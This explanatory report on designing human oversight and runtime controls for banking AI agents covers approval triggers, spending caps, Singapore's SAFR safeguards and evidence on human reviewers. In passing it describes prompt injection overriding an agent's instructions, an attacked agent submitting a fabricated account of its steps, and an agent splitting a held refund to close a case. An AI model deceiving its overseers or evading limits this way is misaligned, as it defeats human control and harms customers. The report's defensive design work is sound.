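Some officials think firms put too much weight on human approval. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board suggested it was more important to retain overall accountability. Accountability gives a manager a reason to choose controls that can stop a payment, but does not itself stop one. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, makes a similar distinction. It defines accountability as identifiable human ownership of a system, and oversight as the means of monitoring, challenging and intervening in its actions. The bank considers human approval important for irreversible or high-impact actions, but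 expects it to have practical limits with agents and therefore wants automatic controls as well.

### From ratings to forms

A bank can make an initial choice of oversight using a table like the invented example below. It should use the inherent ratings, because the residual ratings already reflect the controls it is trying to choose.

| Inherent ratings | Main form of oversight | Example |
|---|---|---|
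| Materiality 1 | Human-in-command, with occasional spot-checks | The research agent |
| Materiality 2 | Human-on-the-loop, with regular samples and customer appeal | An agent that waives small late fees for a few customers |
| Materiality 3, autonomy and complexity 1 or 2 | Human-in-the-loop for significant actions, with customer appeal | An agent that prepares mortgage offers from a fixed checklist |
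| Materiality 3, autonomy or complexity 3 or 4 | Human-in-the-loop for the most harmful actions, human-on-the-loop or AI-assisted oversight for the rest, and customer appeal | The disputes agent |
| Materiality 4 | Human-in-the-loop, possibly with two approvers, or a technical limit before any action that could cause the severe harm | The treasury payment agent |

People remain in command in every row, because somebody has to set the agent's goals and limits. The minimum controls for an autonomy rating of 4 apply even if materiality is 1. For an agent with a complexity rating of 4, the bank could start by having a person approve every significant action, then relax this as it learns how the agent behaves. Other banks may reasonably set different thresholds. The FCA also sees no "one-size-fits-all" approach, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

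One form of oversight is rarely enough for an agent, because its actions differ so much. Han (2026), in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech*, describes four levels of authority that a firm can give the same AI: to assist, recommend, act with approval or act autonomously. In lending, an agent retrieves credit data at the first level, recommends terms at the second, issues terms that a person has approved at the third, and approves or refuses loans itself at the fourth. Han argues that as an agent gains authority, the firm needs more evidence to justify the agent's actions.

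The disputes agent can have different levels of authority within a single case. JPMorgan Chase suggests setting the boundaries according to an action's consequences, reversibility, sensitivity and effects outside the firm. Some actions might need approval from one or two people, and the firm might prohibit others altogether. The bank could apply this to the disputes agent as follows:

- **Reading records:** the agent acts alone, and staff check a sample of the access logs for records it did not need.
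- **Refunds under £200:** the agent pays, and an investigator reviews a random sample afterwards.
- **Refunds of £200 or more:** an investigator approves each one before payment.
- **Refusals:** an investigator approves each one, and the customer can still appeal.
- **Changes to a customer's account details:** the agent cannot make them.

In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues that a bank should be able to explain what risk each human checkpoint controls. Requiring approval for a £5,000 refund controls the risk that the bank cannot recover the money. If the bank also made a clerk sign every finished case file, it might struggle to name a risk that the signature reduced. Pan accepts that a checkpoint may still be necessary for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene there.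 He has an interest in fewer checkpoints because MongoDB sells technology to firms that build agents, but his test applies equally to a bank that has too few.

### The disputes agent's review load

The £200 threshold in the list needs a justification. If a review takes five minutes, an investigator working eight hours without a break can review 96 cases a day. The bank would need about 21 full-time investigators to review all 2,000 cases, but only about two to review the 200 refunds of £200 or more, which make up 66% of the money.

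We can compare the losses the two options prevent by assuming that 2.4% of cases in every band are wrong, that each wrong case costs the bank the full value of the refund, and that investigators detect and stop 70% of the wrong actions they review (their catch rate). Without review, the bank would expect to lose 2.4% of £316,000, or £7,584, a day.

| Refund | Investigators needed | Expected loss a day | Loss prevented a day | Prevented per investigator |
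|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under £200 | 18.8 | £2,592 | £1,814 | £97 |
| £200 to £2,000 | 1.9 | £2,592 | £1,814 | £968 |
| Over £2,000 | 0.2 | £2,400 | £1,680 | £8,064 |
| All | 20.8 | £7,584 | £5,309 | £255 |

Reviewing only refunds of £200 or more prevents £3,494 of losses a day. These refunds account for 66% of the expected loss and review prevents 70% of that, or about 46% of the total. Reviewing every refund prevents 70% of the total, but the 19 extra investigators prevent only £97 of losses a day each. If each costs the bank £200 a day, it spends about £3,750 a day reviewing smaller refunds to prevent £1,814 of losses.

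The bank can also work out the smallest refund worth reviewing. On money alone, a review pays for itself if:

error rate × catch rate × refund > cost of the review

At £200 a day, five minutes of an investigator's time costs £2.08. The refund has to exceed 2.08 ÷ (0.024 × 0.70), or about £124. If only 1% of cases were wrong, the refund would have to exceed about £298. A £200 threshold is reasonable given this uncertainty, but the bank should recalculate it after measuring its own error rate.

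Reviewing every refund prevents more loss only if investigators stay careful under the heavier load. If the bank hired ten investigators instead of 21, they would have 2.4 minutes for each case. If their catch rate fell below 46%, they would prevent less loss than two investigators would by reviewing only the larger refunds and catching 70% of the errors. At a catch rate of 40%, for example, the ten would prevent £3,034 of losses a day, £460 less than the two.

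This comparison assumes that investigators become equally less careful with all refunds, whatever their size, which may understate the benefit of full review. If they still caught 70% of the errors in refunds of £200 or more, but only 20% of the errors in smaller refunds, they would prevent 53% of the loss.

Targeted review also leaves 1,800 small refunds a day unexamined, so a repeated fault could continue for weeks. One more investigator could review a random sample of 90 of them after payment, which would take seven and a half hours. If a new fault causes duplicate refunds in 3% of cases and she recognises 70% of the duplicates she sees, the chance that she finds at least one on the first day is 1 − 0.979⁹⁰, or about 85%. A single duplicate may look like an isolated mistake, but she would probably find more the next day.

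The Financial Stability Board's draft describes firms that set triggers for changing the form of oversight, such as a decline in performance. It also treats more intensive human oversight as a possible temporary measure while a firm fixes the underlying problem. A firm needs enough people to carry out such a plan. If the sample revealed a serious fault and the bank decided to require human approval for every refund, its three investigators could review 288 cases a day while 2,000 arrived. Unless the bank could call in trained staff from elsewhere, more than 1,700 customers a day would join a queue, and some refunds might miss their legal deadline.

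### What the calculation leaves out

The figures exclude refunds the agent wrongly refuses, because the example assumes every case ends in a refund. In the bank's accounts, a wrong refusal looks like a saving. Suppose a man with dementia disputes a £60 payment, contradicts himself about the date, and has no other money for the week. If the agent refuses his claim, a review that ranks cases by value would reach his case near the end. He may also be one of the customers least able to appeal.

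The FCA criticises firms whose inflexible automated journeys create barriers for vulnerable customers, according to *Building AI The Right Way* (2026), a summary of the regulator's October examples by the law firm Lewis Silkin. The FCA also warns against relying too heavily on large language models to identify signs of vulnerability without appropriate testing and safeguards. The bank should therefore not let the disputes agent decide which refusals a person sees. It can instead have an investigator approve every refusal. If the agent proposed 100 refusals a day in addition to the 2,000 refunds, this would take about one more investigator.

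The assumption that every band has the same error rate is also doubtful, because large refunds probably attract more fraud. If 5% of refunds of £200 or more were wrong, and the rate for smaller refunds stayed at 2.4%, targeted review would prevent 56% of the expected loss instead of 46%. But large cases may take longer to review. If each refund over £2,000 took 30 minutes, the bank would need three investigators for targeted review instead of two.

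Investigators can also stop correct refunds. If they held up 2% of the correct refunds they reviewed, about four customers a day would wait for money the bank owed them.

A correct refund does not always solve the customer's problem. McKinsey's *The AI-powered bank* describes a hypothetical bot that handles 90% of disputes without staff, but whose customers call back three days later because nobody has dealt with the cause. The bank's total cost per contact could then rise. In the gym case, the agent correctly refunded £84 but did not find out why the bank had let the payment through. An investigator who checked only the refund would approve it, but the gym will take another £84 next month if the instruction to stop payments is still not working.

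### How much of an agent's cost is oversight

Pan argues that human review can become a significant constraint as firms use agents more widely. According to a figure he cites from the consultancy McKinsey, human oversight accounted for 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a banking customer-service agent.

McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* gives these percentages for agents that perform customer service tasks in banking. Another 20% to 25% of the variable costs goes on tokens, the small pieces of text that model vendors charge for. McKinsey does not name a bank or give a sample, so the percentages are better read as a consultancy's rule of thumb than as a measurement of one agent. They also exclude fixed costs, such as cloud infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent. If fixed costs were as large as variable costs, oversight would make up only 35% to 38% of the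 total.

A high share of spending on oversight does not show that a firm has too much of it, because the share also depends on the price of tokens. If a bank spends £75 on oversight and £25 on tokens, and the price of tokens halves, the share spent on oversight rises from 75% to 86% with no extra reviewing. The share also depends on the form of oversight the bank chooses. If the disputes agent's tokens cost 7p a case, or £140 a day, targeted review of the larger refunds would account for about 75% of the combined cost of oversight and tokens, and reviewing everything for about 97%.

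An agent can still save money when it needs a lot of human oversight. In McKinsey's illustration of opening a bank account, five to seven agents do the work and two to four teams of people oversee them, yet the total cost per customer falls from $50–$150 to $10–$30. McKinsey expects risk and functional experts to review 10% to 20% of the agents' runs in such onboarding work. These benchmarks come from a firm that advises companies on adopting AI, so a bank should check them against its own costs.

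McKinsey recommends redesigning work so that fewer cases need human review. That makes sense if the agent makes fewer mistakes or the cases become simpler. But a bank could also reduce the number of reviews by making its alerts less sensitive, which would lower the cost of oversight and let more errors through.

### What banks have chosen

Public accounts of agents in banks seldom state who approves what. The Asian Banker describes one exception, a case study from the Financial Stability Board's draft. A large international bank, which the article does not name, built an agent that proposes fraud-detection rules. The agent works on top of systems that monitor more than 80 million signals a day from payments and digital banking. The bank's fraud analysts review and approve every new rule before it goes live.

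The agent has helped create or update three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. According to the article, it also helped cut fraud losses by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year, compared with the same period in 2025. The figures do not isolate the effect of the agent or of human approval. It would help to know how many proposed rules the analysts rejected and how many approved rules later blocked genuine payments.

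The Asian Banker calls this the most hands-on form of oversight. That is true of the rules, but a live rule can apply to huge numbers of transactions that no analyst approves. The bank seems to have put its reviewers where one decision controls many others, which makes careful review practical. It also makes each mistake more serious, since a bad rule that wrongly declined 0.1% of a million card payments would affect 1,000 of them.

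DBS Bank's automatic scam warnings are closer to human-in-command, though the bank does not present them as an agent's work. The Asian Banker reports that DBS has begun building a "control plane", a shared layer of software for managing agents in work such as customer service and preparing credit memos. The article does not explain which of these agents' actions need a person's approval.

JPMorgan Chase has been more cautious about its most autonomous agents. Its chief analytics officer, Derek Waldron, described plans to deploy agents that could run by themselves for hours in 2026, but said longer-running agents were not yet ready for corporate use because of security concerns. In its July response to the Financial Stability Board, the bank said it was still building its control framework to support more advanced agents in the future.

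## Setting limits and approval triggers before an agent acts

A bank that wants an investigator to approve every refund of £200 or more has to make the disputes agent wait for her approval. Enforcing this rule with ordinary software between the agent and the payment interface is safer than writing it into the agent's instructions, which a prompt injection in the customer's message might override. If the agent tries to pay £5,000, the payment doesn't go through until the software has checked it.

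The software compares each instruction with the agent's mandate, the written and technically enforced statement of what the agent may do, for whom and up to what limits. Software has to enforce the mandate because the bank would otherwise depend on the agent to follow it. The mandate also has to be written down, because the risk team cannot easily challenge a limit that exists only in the software, and a programmer may later change it without knowing why it was there.

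### How a check before execution works

In the gym case, the agent proposes at step 10 to refund £84 to the customer. No money has moved yet. The agent's request names the case, the amount, the receiving account and the reason, and the checking software then takes these steps:

1. It confirms that the request comes from the disputes agent and not from another program using its name.
2. It retrieves the agent's mandate.
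3. It looks up the facts in the bank's own records. The card payment was for £84, the bank has not refunded it before, and the receiving account has been the customer's for six years.
4. It compares the request with the mandate. The refund is under £200, does not exceed the original payment and goes to an established account, so the software allows it.
5. It records the request, the facts, the rules it applied and the result, and passes the instruction to the payment interface.

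If the refund had been £840, the software would have held it and sent the case to an investigator. If the agent had tried to change the customer's account details, the software would have blocked the attempt.

Step 3 is easy to neglect. If the software took the original payment amount from the agent's request, an agent that misread £84 as £184 could overpay by £100 and still pass.

An approval also has to apply to one exact payment. Suppose an investigator approves an £840 refund, and text in the customer's message then leads the agent to change the account. The software should reject the instruction because it no longer matches what she approved. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), a draft proposal for an internet standard, would tie the authority for a payment to its amount, currency, beneficiary, payment network, mandate and purpose, and let a program use that authority only once.

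Single use would stop the bank from paying the same refund twice, but it would not have prevented the duplicate refunds described earlier, which the bank paid only once, after the merchant had already returned the money. To prevent those, the software would have to hold a refund whenever the merchant database returned a code the software did not recognise.

This kind of check confirms that the agent was allowed to make a payment, but not that the payment was correct. If the agent matches the billing company to the wrong gym, the refund is still small and goes to the customer's usual account. At the invented error rate of 2.4%, about 43 of the 1,800 small refunds each day would be wrong, and most of them would pass the check.

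### Singapore's white paper on runtime safeguards

On 3 July 2026, MAS, Singapore's financial regulator, published an industry white paper called Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), which proposes such a check for AI agents in finance. "Runtime" means while the agent is working, rather than while developers are building or testing it. MAS wrote the paper with eight companies. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists them as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorgan Chase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

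In SAFR, an agent submits a "governance envelope" with each proposed action. This is a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI* describes four components that handle it:

- Agent identity matches the request to an agent in the firm's register before any other check begins.
- The controls repository holds the rules, which come from the law, the firm's policies, its product terms and any mandate the user has given.
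- The disposition engine applies the relevant rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
- The audit log records every decision in a form that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

The four outcomes are to deny the action, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically, or "observe" it, which means the software lets it go ahead but flags it for monitoring. A bank could choose "observe" for a small refund with an unusual feature. Observing the refund would help staff find a pattern, but it would not protect the customer in that case.

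One of SAFR's examples is payments and treasury work, in which agents carry out routine transactions within mandates the firm has set in advance. A hypothetical mandate might let an agent make transfers of up to £1 million between a bank's own accounts, provided both are on a list. The software would execute a £400,000 transfer between two listed accounts, escalate one of £3 million, and deny any transfer to an unlisted account. According to the MAS announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026), this use of agents increases efficiency and reduces operational friction. The announcement gives no figures for errors or blocked payments, so it is weak evidence that the checks work.

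According to Fintech News Singapore, a firm can build SAFR by designing the agent to produce the record before each action, or by installing a gateway that intercepts the calls an existing agent makes to other systems. The gateway seems safer, because an agent with no other route to the payment interface cannot skip it. But intercepted calls may not contain the agent's reasons, which an investigator would want. A bank could have the agent supply the record and the gateway enforce the rules.

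Even a complete record may be false. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) cites the white paper's warning that a sophisticated attack could make an agent submit a fabricated but consistent account of its steps. Boksic recommends comparing that account with an independent record of the calls the agent made. His employer sells software that keeps such records, but the advice is sound, and a bank could follow it with its own logs.

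According to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026), SAFR sets no supervisory expectations and does not indicate what future ones might be. A Singapore bank could therefore ignore SAFR, but MAS's guidelines on AI risk management would still apply to its agents.

### What the agent should be unable to do

The check has fewer harmful actions to catch if the agent cannot attempt most of them. Under the principle of least privilege, a bank gives an agent only the access its task requires. The disputes agent needs to read the customer's payments and messages, write to the case file and request a refund. It does not need to read her husband's messages, and its access to her record can end when the case closes.

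Narrow access can lead an agent to the wrong conclusion. The agent solved the gym case because it could search five weeks of messages. If the bank had let it read only the message that opened the dispute, the agent might have reported a fraud. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent ask an investigator for more access when a case needs it.

IMDA, the Singapore authority whose framework helped with the ratings, notes that a firm can set separate permissions for each agent when several work together. The bank could bar the agent that reads customers' messages from making payments, and have a second agent pay refunds after receiving only the case number, amount and account. A fraudster's text would then never reach the agent that pays, though it might still deceive the first agent into requesting the refund. The arrangement adds complexity, because the bank has to test two agents and the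 link between them.

Least privilege is hardest to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen and browser. As IMDA explains, such an agent can do anything a person could do with the same computer. If the disputes agent worked this way in a clerk's account, it could open every page the clerk can.

Each agent also needs its own identity. If the disputes agent used the login of a clerk who may pay up to £10,000, it would inherit her limit, and the logs would not show which of them had made a payment. The bank also could not withdraw the agent's access without locking her out.

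The bank should prohibit the agent from taking some actions even with approval. The disputes agent must not change a customer's account details, because anyone who could make it do so and then pay a refund could steal money. Employees make these changes themselves in a separate system. The agent must also be unable to change its own mandate.

For actions that could do the most harm, the bank can require dual authorisation, meaning approval by two people. If each person independently catches 70% of wrong payments, together they catch 91%, because both miss only 9% (0.3 × 0.3). If the second person just trusts the first, they still catch only 70%. Neither the agent's own proposal nor the opinion of a second agent running on the same model should count as one of the two approvals.

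### Choosing approval triggers

An approval trigger is a condition that makes an agent stop and wait for a person's approval. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. According to Boksic, SAFR's disposition engine takes five factors into account: reversibility, the money at stake, the severity of the effect on the customer, regulatory sensitivity, and whether the action is new or abnormal. A bank has to turn such factors into conditions that software can test. For the disputes agent, they might look like this:

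| Trigger | Condition | What it could catch | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | The refund is £200 or more | A £5,000 payment on a false claim | A fault in every small refund |
| New payee | Someone added or changed the receiving account in the past 30 days | A refund to a fraudster's new account | A fraudster who waits 31 days |
| Irreversibility | The bank could not undo the action, such as an email to a new address | A customer's payment history sent to a stranger | A card block, which staff can lift but which does harm at once |
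| Uncertainty | Records conflict, evidence is missing, or repeated runs disagree | A doubtful match between two merchants | An error the agent makes every time |
| Departure from scope | The agent requests a tool or record outside the dispute | A search of the husband's messages | Misuse of a tool the case does require |

Any one of these conditions should be enough to stop the agent. If the bank required two of them, a £5,000 refund to an established account would go out without approval.

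The new-payee trigger is worth using alongside the value trigger because it adds little work. If 2% of small refunds go to recently changed accounts, it adds 36 reviews a day, or three hours' work. The irreversibility trigger needs a narrower definition. The bank may be unable to recover any refund once the customer has spent it, so a trigger for every payment that might be irreversible would stop all 2,000 refunds. The bank could apply the irreversibility trigger only to other actions and rely on the value and new-payee triggers for refunds.

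"Scope" also needs a definition, because a useful agent often departs from its plan. The disputes agent began by looking for fraud and ended with a cancelled gym membership, but it stayed within its purpose of deciding a dispute. Software can't directly determine whether an agent is still serving its purpose, but it can check for signs that it isn't, such as a request for another person's record, the use of a tool that disputes never require, or a case that has taken 40 steps instead of the usual 12.

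### Why stated confidence is a weak trigger

A language model generates the words "95% confident" in the same way as the rest of its answer, so the figure may or may not match how often the agent is right. The bank can only find out by comparing stated confidence with outcomes. Until it does, it cannot know whether a rule that stops the agent when its stated confidence falls below 80% will stop it at the right times.

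Suppose experienced investigators rework 2,000 closed cases and group them by the confidence the agent stated at the time.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | 1,700 | 34 | 98% |
| 80% to under 95% | 250 | 10 | 96% |
| Under 80% | 50 | 3 | 94% |
| All | 2,000 | 47 | 98% |

With a trigger at 80% confidence, investigators would see only 3 of the 47 wrong cases. Raising it to 95% would show them 13, but they would have to review 300 cases. A random selection of 300 would contain about seven wrong cases, so the agent's confidence is somewhat useful for finding errors. It is still a poor safeguard, since 34 of the 47 errors (72%) are in the group where the agent was most confident.

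The agent in this example is not overconfident, because it is right 98% of the time when it claims at least 95% confidence. Most of its errors are still in that group, despite the low error rate, because most cases are in it. An overconfident agent would be worse, and a bank that had not tested its agent would not know whether it was overconfident.

The result of such a test may not last, because "95%" may mean something different after a vendor replaces the model. The bank should therefore repeat the test after every significant change. Fraudsters can also raise the agent's confidence with convincing false evidence. The bank can use low confidence as a reason to review more cases, but it should never let high confidence exempt a case from another trigger. For example, a £5,000 refund should wait for approval even if the agent reports 99% confidence.

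### Limits on the total

All the triggers so far apply to one action at a time. If the disputes agent can pay up to £200 per case without approval, it can pay £360,000 across 1,800 cases in a day without breaking its limit, compared with an expected total of £108,000. The £200 limit also doesn't restrict the number of refunds, so the agent could pay far more if claims rose suddenly.

The bank can close this gap with a cumulative cap, a limit on the total over a period. Suppose the cap for small refunds is £130,000 a day, about 20% above the expected total. When the next refund would exceed the cap, the software holds it and all later ones until a person has found out why the total is so high. The bank should base the cap on its own records. If small refunds reached £124,000 on the busiest day of the past year, a £130,000 cap would not have held up any refunds that year, but a £115,000 cap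 might have done so on many days.

Suppose fraudsters find a false story that the agent accepts, and submit 1,000 extra claims in one day at an average of £180. With no cap, the bank would lose £180,000. False claims would arrive at £22,500 an hour on top of the usual £13,500, so the agent would reach the daily cap after about three hours and 40 minutes, having paid about £81,000 in false claims. If the bank also had an hourly cap of £18,000, the agent would reach it in half an hour, after paying about £11,000 in false claims. An hourly cap will probably stop the agent more often on ordinary days, because claims do not arrive evenly.

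When an agent reaches a cap, genuine customers also have to wait for their refunds. Some of those refunds may have a legal deadline, so somebody must be available to investigate promptly.

The software must deduct each refund from the amount left under the cap when it approves the refund, rather than when the money is paid. Suppose £200 remains and the agent is handling 20 cases at once, each with a £150 refund. If the software checks every request against the same £200, it will approve all 20 and exceed the cap by £2,800. If it deducts the first £150 immediately, only £50 remains, which is too little for any of the other 19.

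A cumulative cap does not detect small faults. If the agent wrongly paid duplicates in 3% of small cases, the total would rise by only £3,240, to £111,240. The bank would still depend on random samples to find that error.

### Citigroup's US$444 billion order

In 2022 Citigroup's London trading business lost US$48 million after limiting the size of single orders but not their total. A person made the original mistake, and no AI agent was involved. But the trade passed through automatic checks much like those a bank would put around an agent, and two UK regulators published detailed accounts of how each check performed.

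On 2 May 2022 a trader wanted to sell a basket of shares worth US$58 million, according to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for their value. This created orders worth US$444 billion across 349 stocks.

The trader then checked a field meant to show the basket's value, calculated as the number of units times the price. The price data was unavailable, so the software used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

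Citigroup's order system had two kinds of limit. A trader could not override a hard block but could dismiss a soft one.

| Limit | Type | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| US$2 billion or 200 million shares for a single order | Hard | Stopped 58 orders worth US$248 billion |
| US$50 million, or 30% of a stock's average daily trading, for a single order | Soft | The trader dismissed the warnings |
| US$100 million for the whole basket | Soft | The warning gave no total because data was missing, and the trader dismissed it |
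| A fixed maximum for the whole basket | Hard | London did not have one |

The hard blocks on single orders worked as designed, but 291 orders, together worth US$196 billion, were each small enough to pass. Citigroup's New York desk had used a hard block on the total value of a basket since 2013, and by 2022 the limit was US$4 billion. The FCA concluded that the same block in London would have cancelled every order.

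The soft blocks failed because they were too easy to dismiss. The system put 711 warnings into a single pop-up window that showed 18 lines at a time. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) records that 65 of the warnings were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader dismissed all the soft ones with one click, without scrolling down. Another window then showed the remaining total, about US$196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

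Later controls blocked or suspended most of the orders, but Citigroup sold US$1.4 billion of shares before the trader noticed the mistake and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order. An index of European shares briefly fell by just over 4%. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

A soft block resembles an approval trigger, but Citigroup asked for approval from the person who had made the mistake. Someone who did not propose the disputes agent's refunds should approve or reject each one separately. She may still need help noticing errors. The software must also hold any payment that it lacks the data to check. When Citigroup's system could not calculate the basket's value, it showed a warning that the trader could dismiss.

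A limit can be too loose to stop a large error. After the incident, Citigroup introduced a US$4 billion hard block on baskets in London and cut the limit for a single order from US$2 billion to US$250 million. The new basket limit is still about 69 times the US$58 million the trader meant to sell, so it would not stop a basket 50 times too large. A trading desk may need that much room for its largest legitimate trades. The usual answer is an approval trigger well below the hard block, provided that nobody can dismiss it as easily as the trader did.

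Limits also become outdated. Another Citigroup control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020 staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the new threshold until after the error in May 2022. The FCA found that the original 5% threshold would have reduced the value of the shares sold. If a bank raises the disputes agent's daily cap for a busy week, it should give the higher cap an expiry date.

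The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately without following a trade through all of them. To test the disputes agent's controls, a bank could submit a false £5,000 claim in a copy of its systems. It would then check that the refund stops before reaching the payment interface, even if the agent approves it.

### Payments split to stay below a limit

Even with a daily cap on the agent, one customer could collect a large sum through small refunds. A fraudster could dispute £900 of purchases as five claims of £180. Each claim would be below the £200 approval threshold, and together they would barely affect a daily cap of £130,000. The software should also add up refunds by customer and by receiving account over a period such as 30 days. If the £200 threshold applied to that total, the first £180 would go through and the second would wait for approval. If 3% of small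 refunds triggered this rule, investigators would have 54 more cases a day, or four and a half hours' work.

People often split payments for innocent reasons. If the bank had let three payments of £84 go to the gym after the cancellation, the agent might refund them one at a time. The refunds would total £252, but each would be below the £200 threshold. An agent might also split a refund after the software held the full amount, because smaller requests would let it close the case. The software should treat a second request in the same case as part of the first.

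Splitting an order can cause losses even when everyone means to follow the rules. In an earlier Citigroup incident, in May 2018, a client wanted to move its shares to Citigroup from another bank. According to the PRA, Citigroup was to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the day's closing price. The exchange rejected orders worth more than €20 million, so staff split the purchase into 2,000,000 and 1,516,027 shares. Only the larger part reached the closing auction in time, and staff did not notice until afterwards that the exchange had also rejected the matching sale. The unmatched purchase pushed up the closing price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost US$2.7 million. When several actions depend on one another, the check should approve them together or not at all.

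Singapore already requires banks to apply a cumulative limit to some customers' transfers. If a scammer is rapidly draining an account with at least S$50,000 in it, the bank must block or hold transfers that would take more than half of the balance within 24 hours, and must verify them with the account holder or notify her, according to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026). Major retail banks have since adopted a related measure that counts a series of transactions as well as a single one. If an account held S$60,000, the tenth transfer of S$3,100 would take the total past half of the balance, even though each transfer was only about 5% of it.

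Adding up payments by customer does not catch fraud spread across many customers. If 40 people a day use the same false story to claim £60 each, the bank loses £2,400 a day without any of them exceeding a personal limit. The software could also count refunds by merchant and by the reason the agent gives, and stop when either count rises far above normal. Fraudsters could respond by spreading their claims across more merchants and reasons. The bank would then have to rely on investigators to recognise the story.

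## Making human review catch errors

When software holds a £5,000 refund for approval, the bank depends on an investigator to notice if the claim is false. Most of the evidence on how well people do such work comes from experiments, few of which involved bank staff, though a large study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre did.

### Bank staff who received AI advice

In 2023 the centre recruited 1,411 professionals in Germany and Italy, half from banking and half from human resources, for a study reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first asked 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the lending version, each applicant received 100 points, which grew to 300, and decided how many to return to the lender. The bank staff then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay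 depended on how much one of their chosen applicants returned.

About a third of the professionals decided without a model's grades. Another third saw grades from a "fair" model that used the applicants' age, education, income and interview score. The rest saw grades from a "generic" model that also used gender and nationality, and the researchers warned them that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

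The warning did not prevent discrimination. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair model showed no gender bias, while those who used the generic model, which gave men better grades, favoured men.

Yet the professionals did not follow the AI blindly. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the professionals chose the applicant with the better overall grade only about 55% of the time, even when the grades were two points apart. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to ignore useful advice because it comes from a machine. They also found that participants overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences.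 A reviewer at the bank could similarly reject correct refunds to customers she instinctively distrusts.

These results are relevant to banks because the participants worked in the field, 44% with more than five years' experience. But they were choosing between strangers for about €4 and never learned how their choices turned out. An investigator, by contrast, checks whether a finished case is right and can consult the records. The experiment shows that AI advice can influence professionals who often disregard it, but it does not measure what share of an agent's errors a bank's staff would catch.

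In a University of Washington hiring experiment, participants chose three of five candidates to interview. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI advice, according to HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

### Does a reviewer improve on the AI?

Adding a person to an AI system does not always improve the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, which statisticians usually consider small. Combinations did better when the people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate.

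Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. An October 2026 preprint by the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, in *AutoAnalysis*) covers 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but in experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may change.

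A useful reviewer can lower overall accuracy. Suppose the disputes agent proposes 1,000 refunds, of which 24 are wrong. An investigator catches 70% of the errors, leaving 7, but also rejects 2% of the 976 correct refunds, or about 20. There are now 27 wrong decisions instead of 24. The bank may still be better off, because it can pay a wrongly rejected refund the next day but may never recover money it paid to a fraudster. A bank should therefore count missed errors and wrongful rejections separately.

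### People who approve an agent's actions

Most of the evidence on supervising agents comes from software development, where people use agents most. Anthropic, a US AI company, sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, the agent used to ask the user's permission before running a command.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

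That fall looks like fatigue, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been less careful from the start, since people who approve everything without reading get through more requests. The testers also worked in a test environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. Anthropic published the figures to explain why it was replacing approval requests with its own checker. Trained investigators who handle real money would probably do better than 13.6%, but only testing them would show whether they would reach 70%.

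Anthropic also reports that ordinary users reject 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Most single commands are harmless, and people may reject a safe plan simply because they prefer another, so the gap does not measure how careful they are. Still, a plan gives a person more to judge. An investigator who sees a whole dispute can ask whether the customer's story makes sense, but she could not do that if the agent asked her to approve each database search.

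Experienced Claude Code users let the agent act without approval more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study, in which new users let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. A summary by jc-aiwiki puts the figure at more than 40% for users with at least 750 sessions. Their interruption rate was about 9%, compared with 5% for beginners. Part of the increase in sessions without approval may reflect users adjusting a default setting that required approval for every action, as Anthropic acknowledged in text reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

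These users seem to have moved from approving actions to watching the agent and stepping in. That can work for code, because programmers can usually restore an earlier version, but it is less suitable for large payments.

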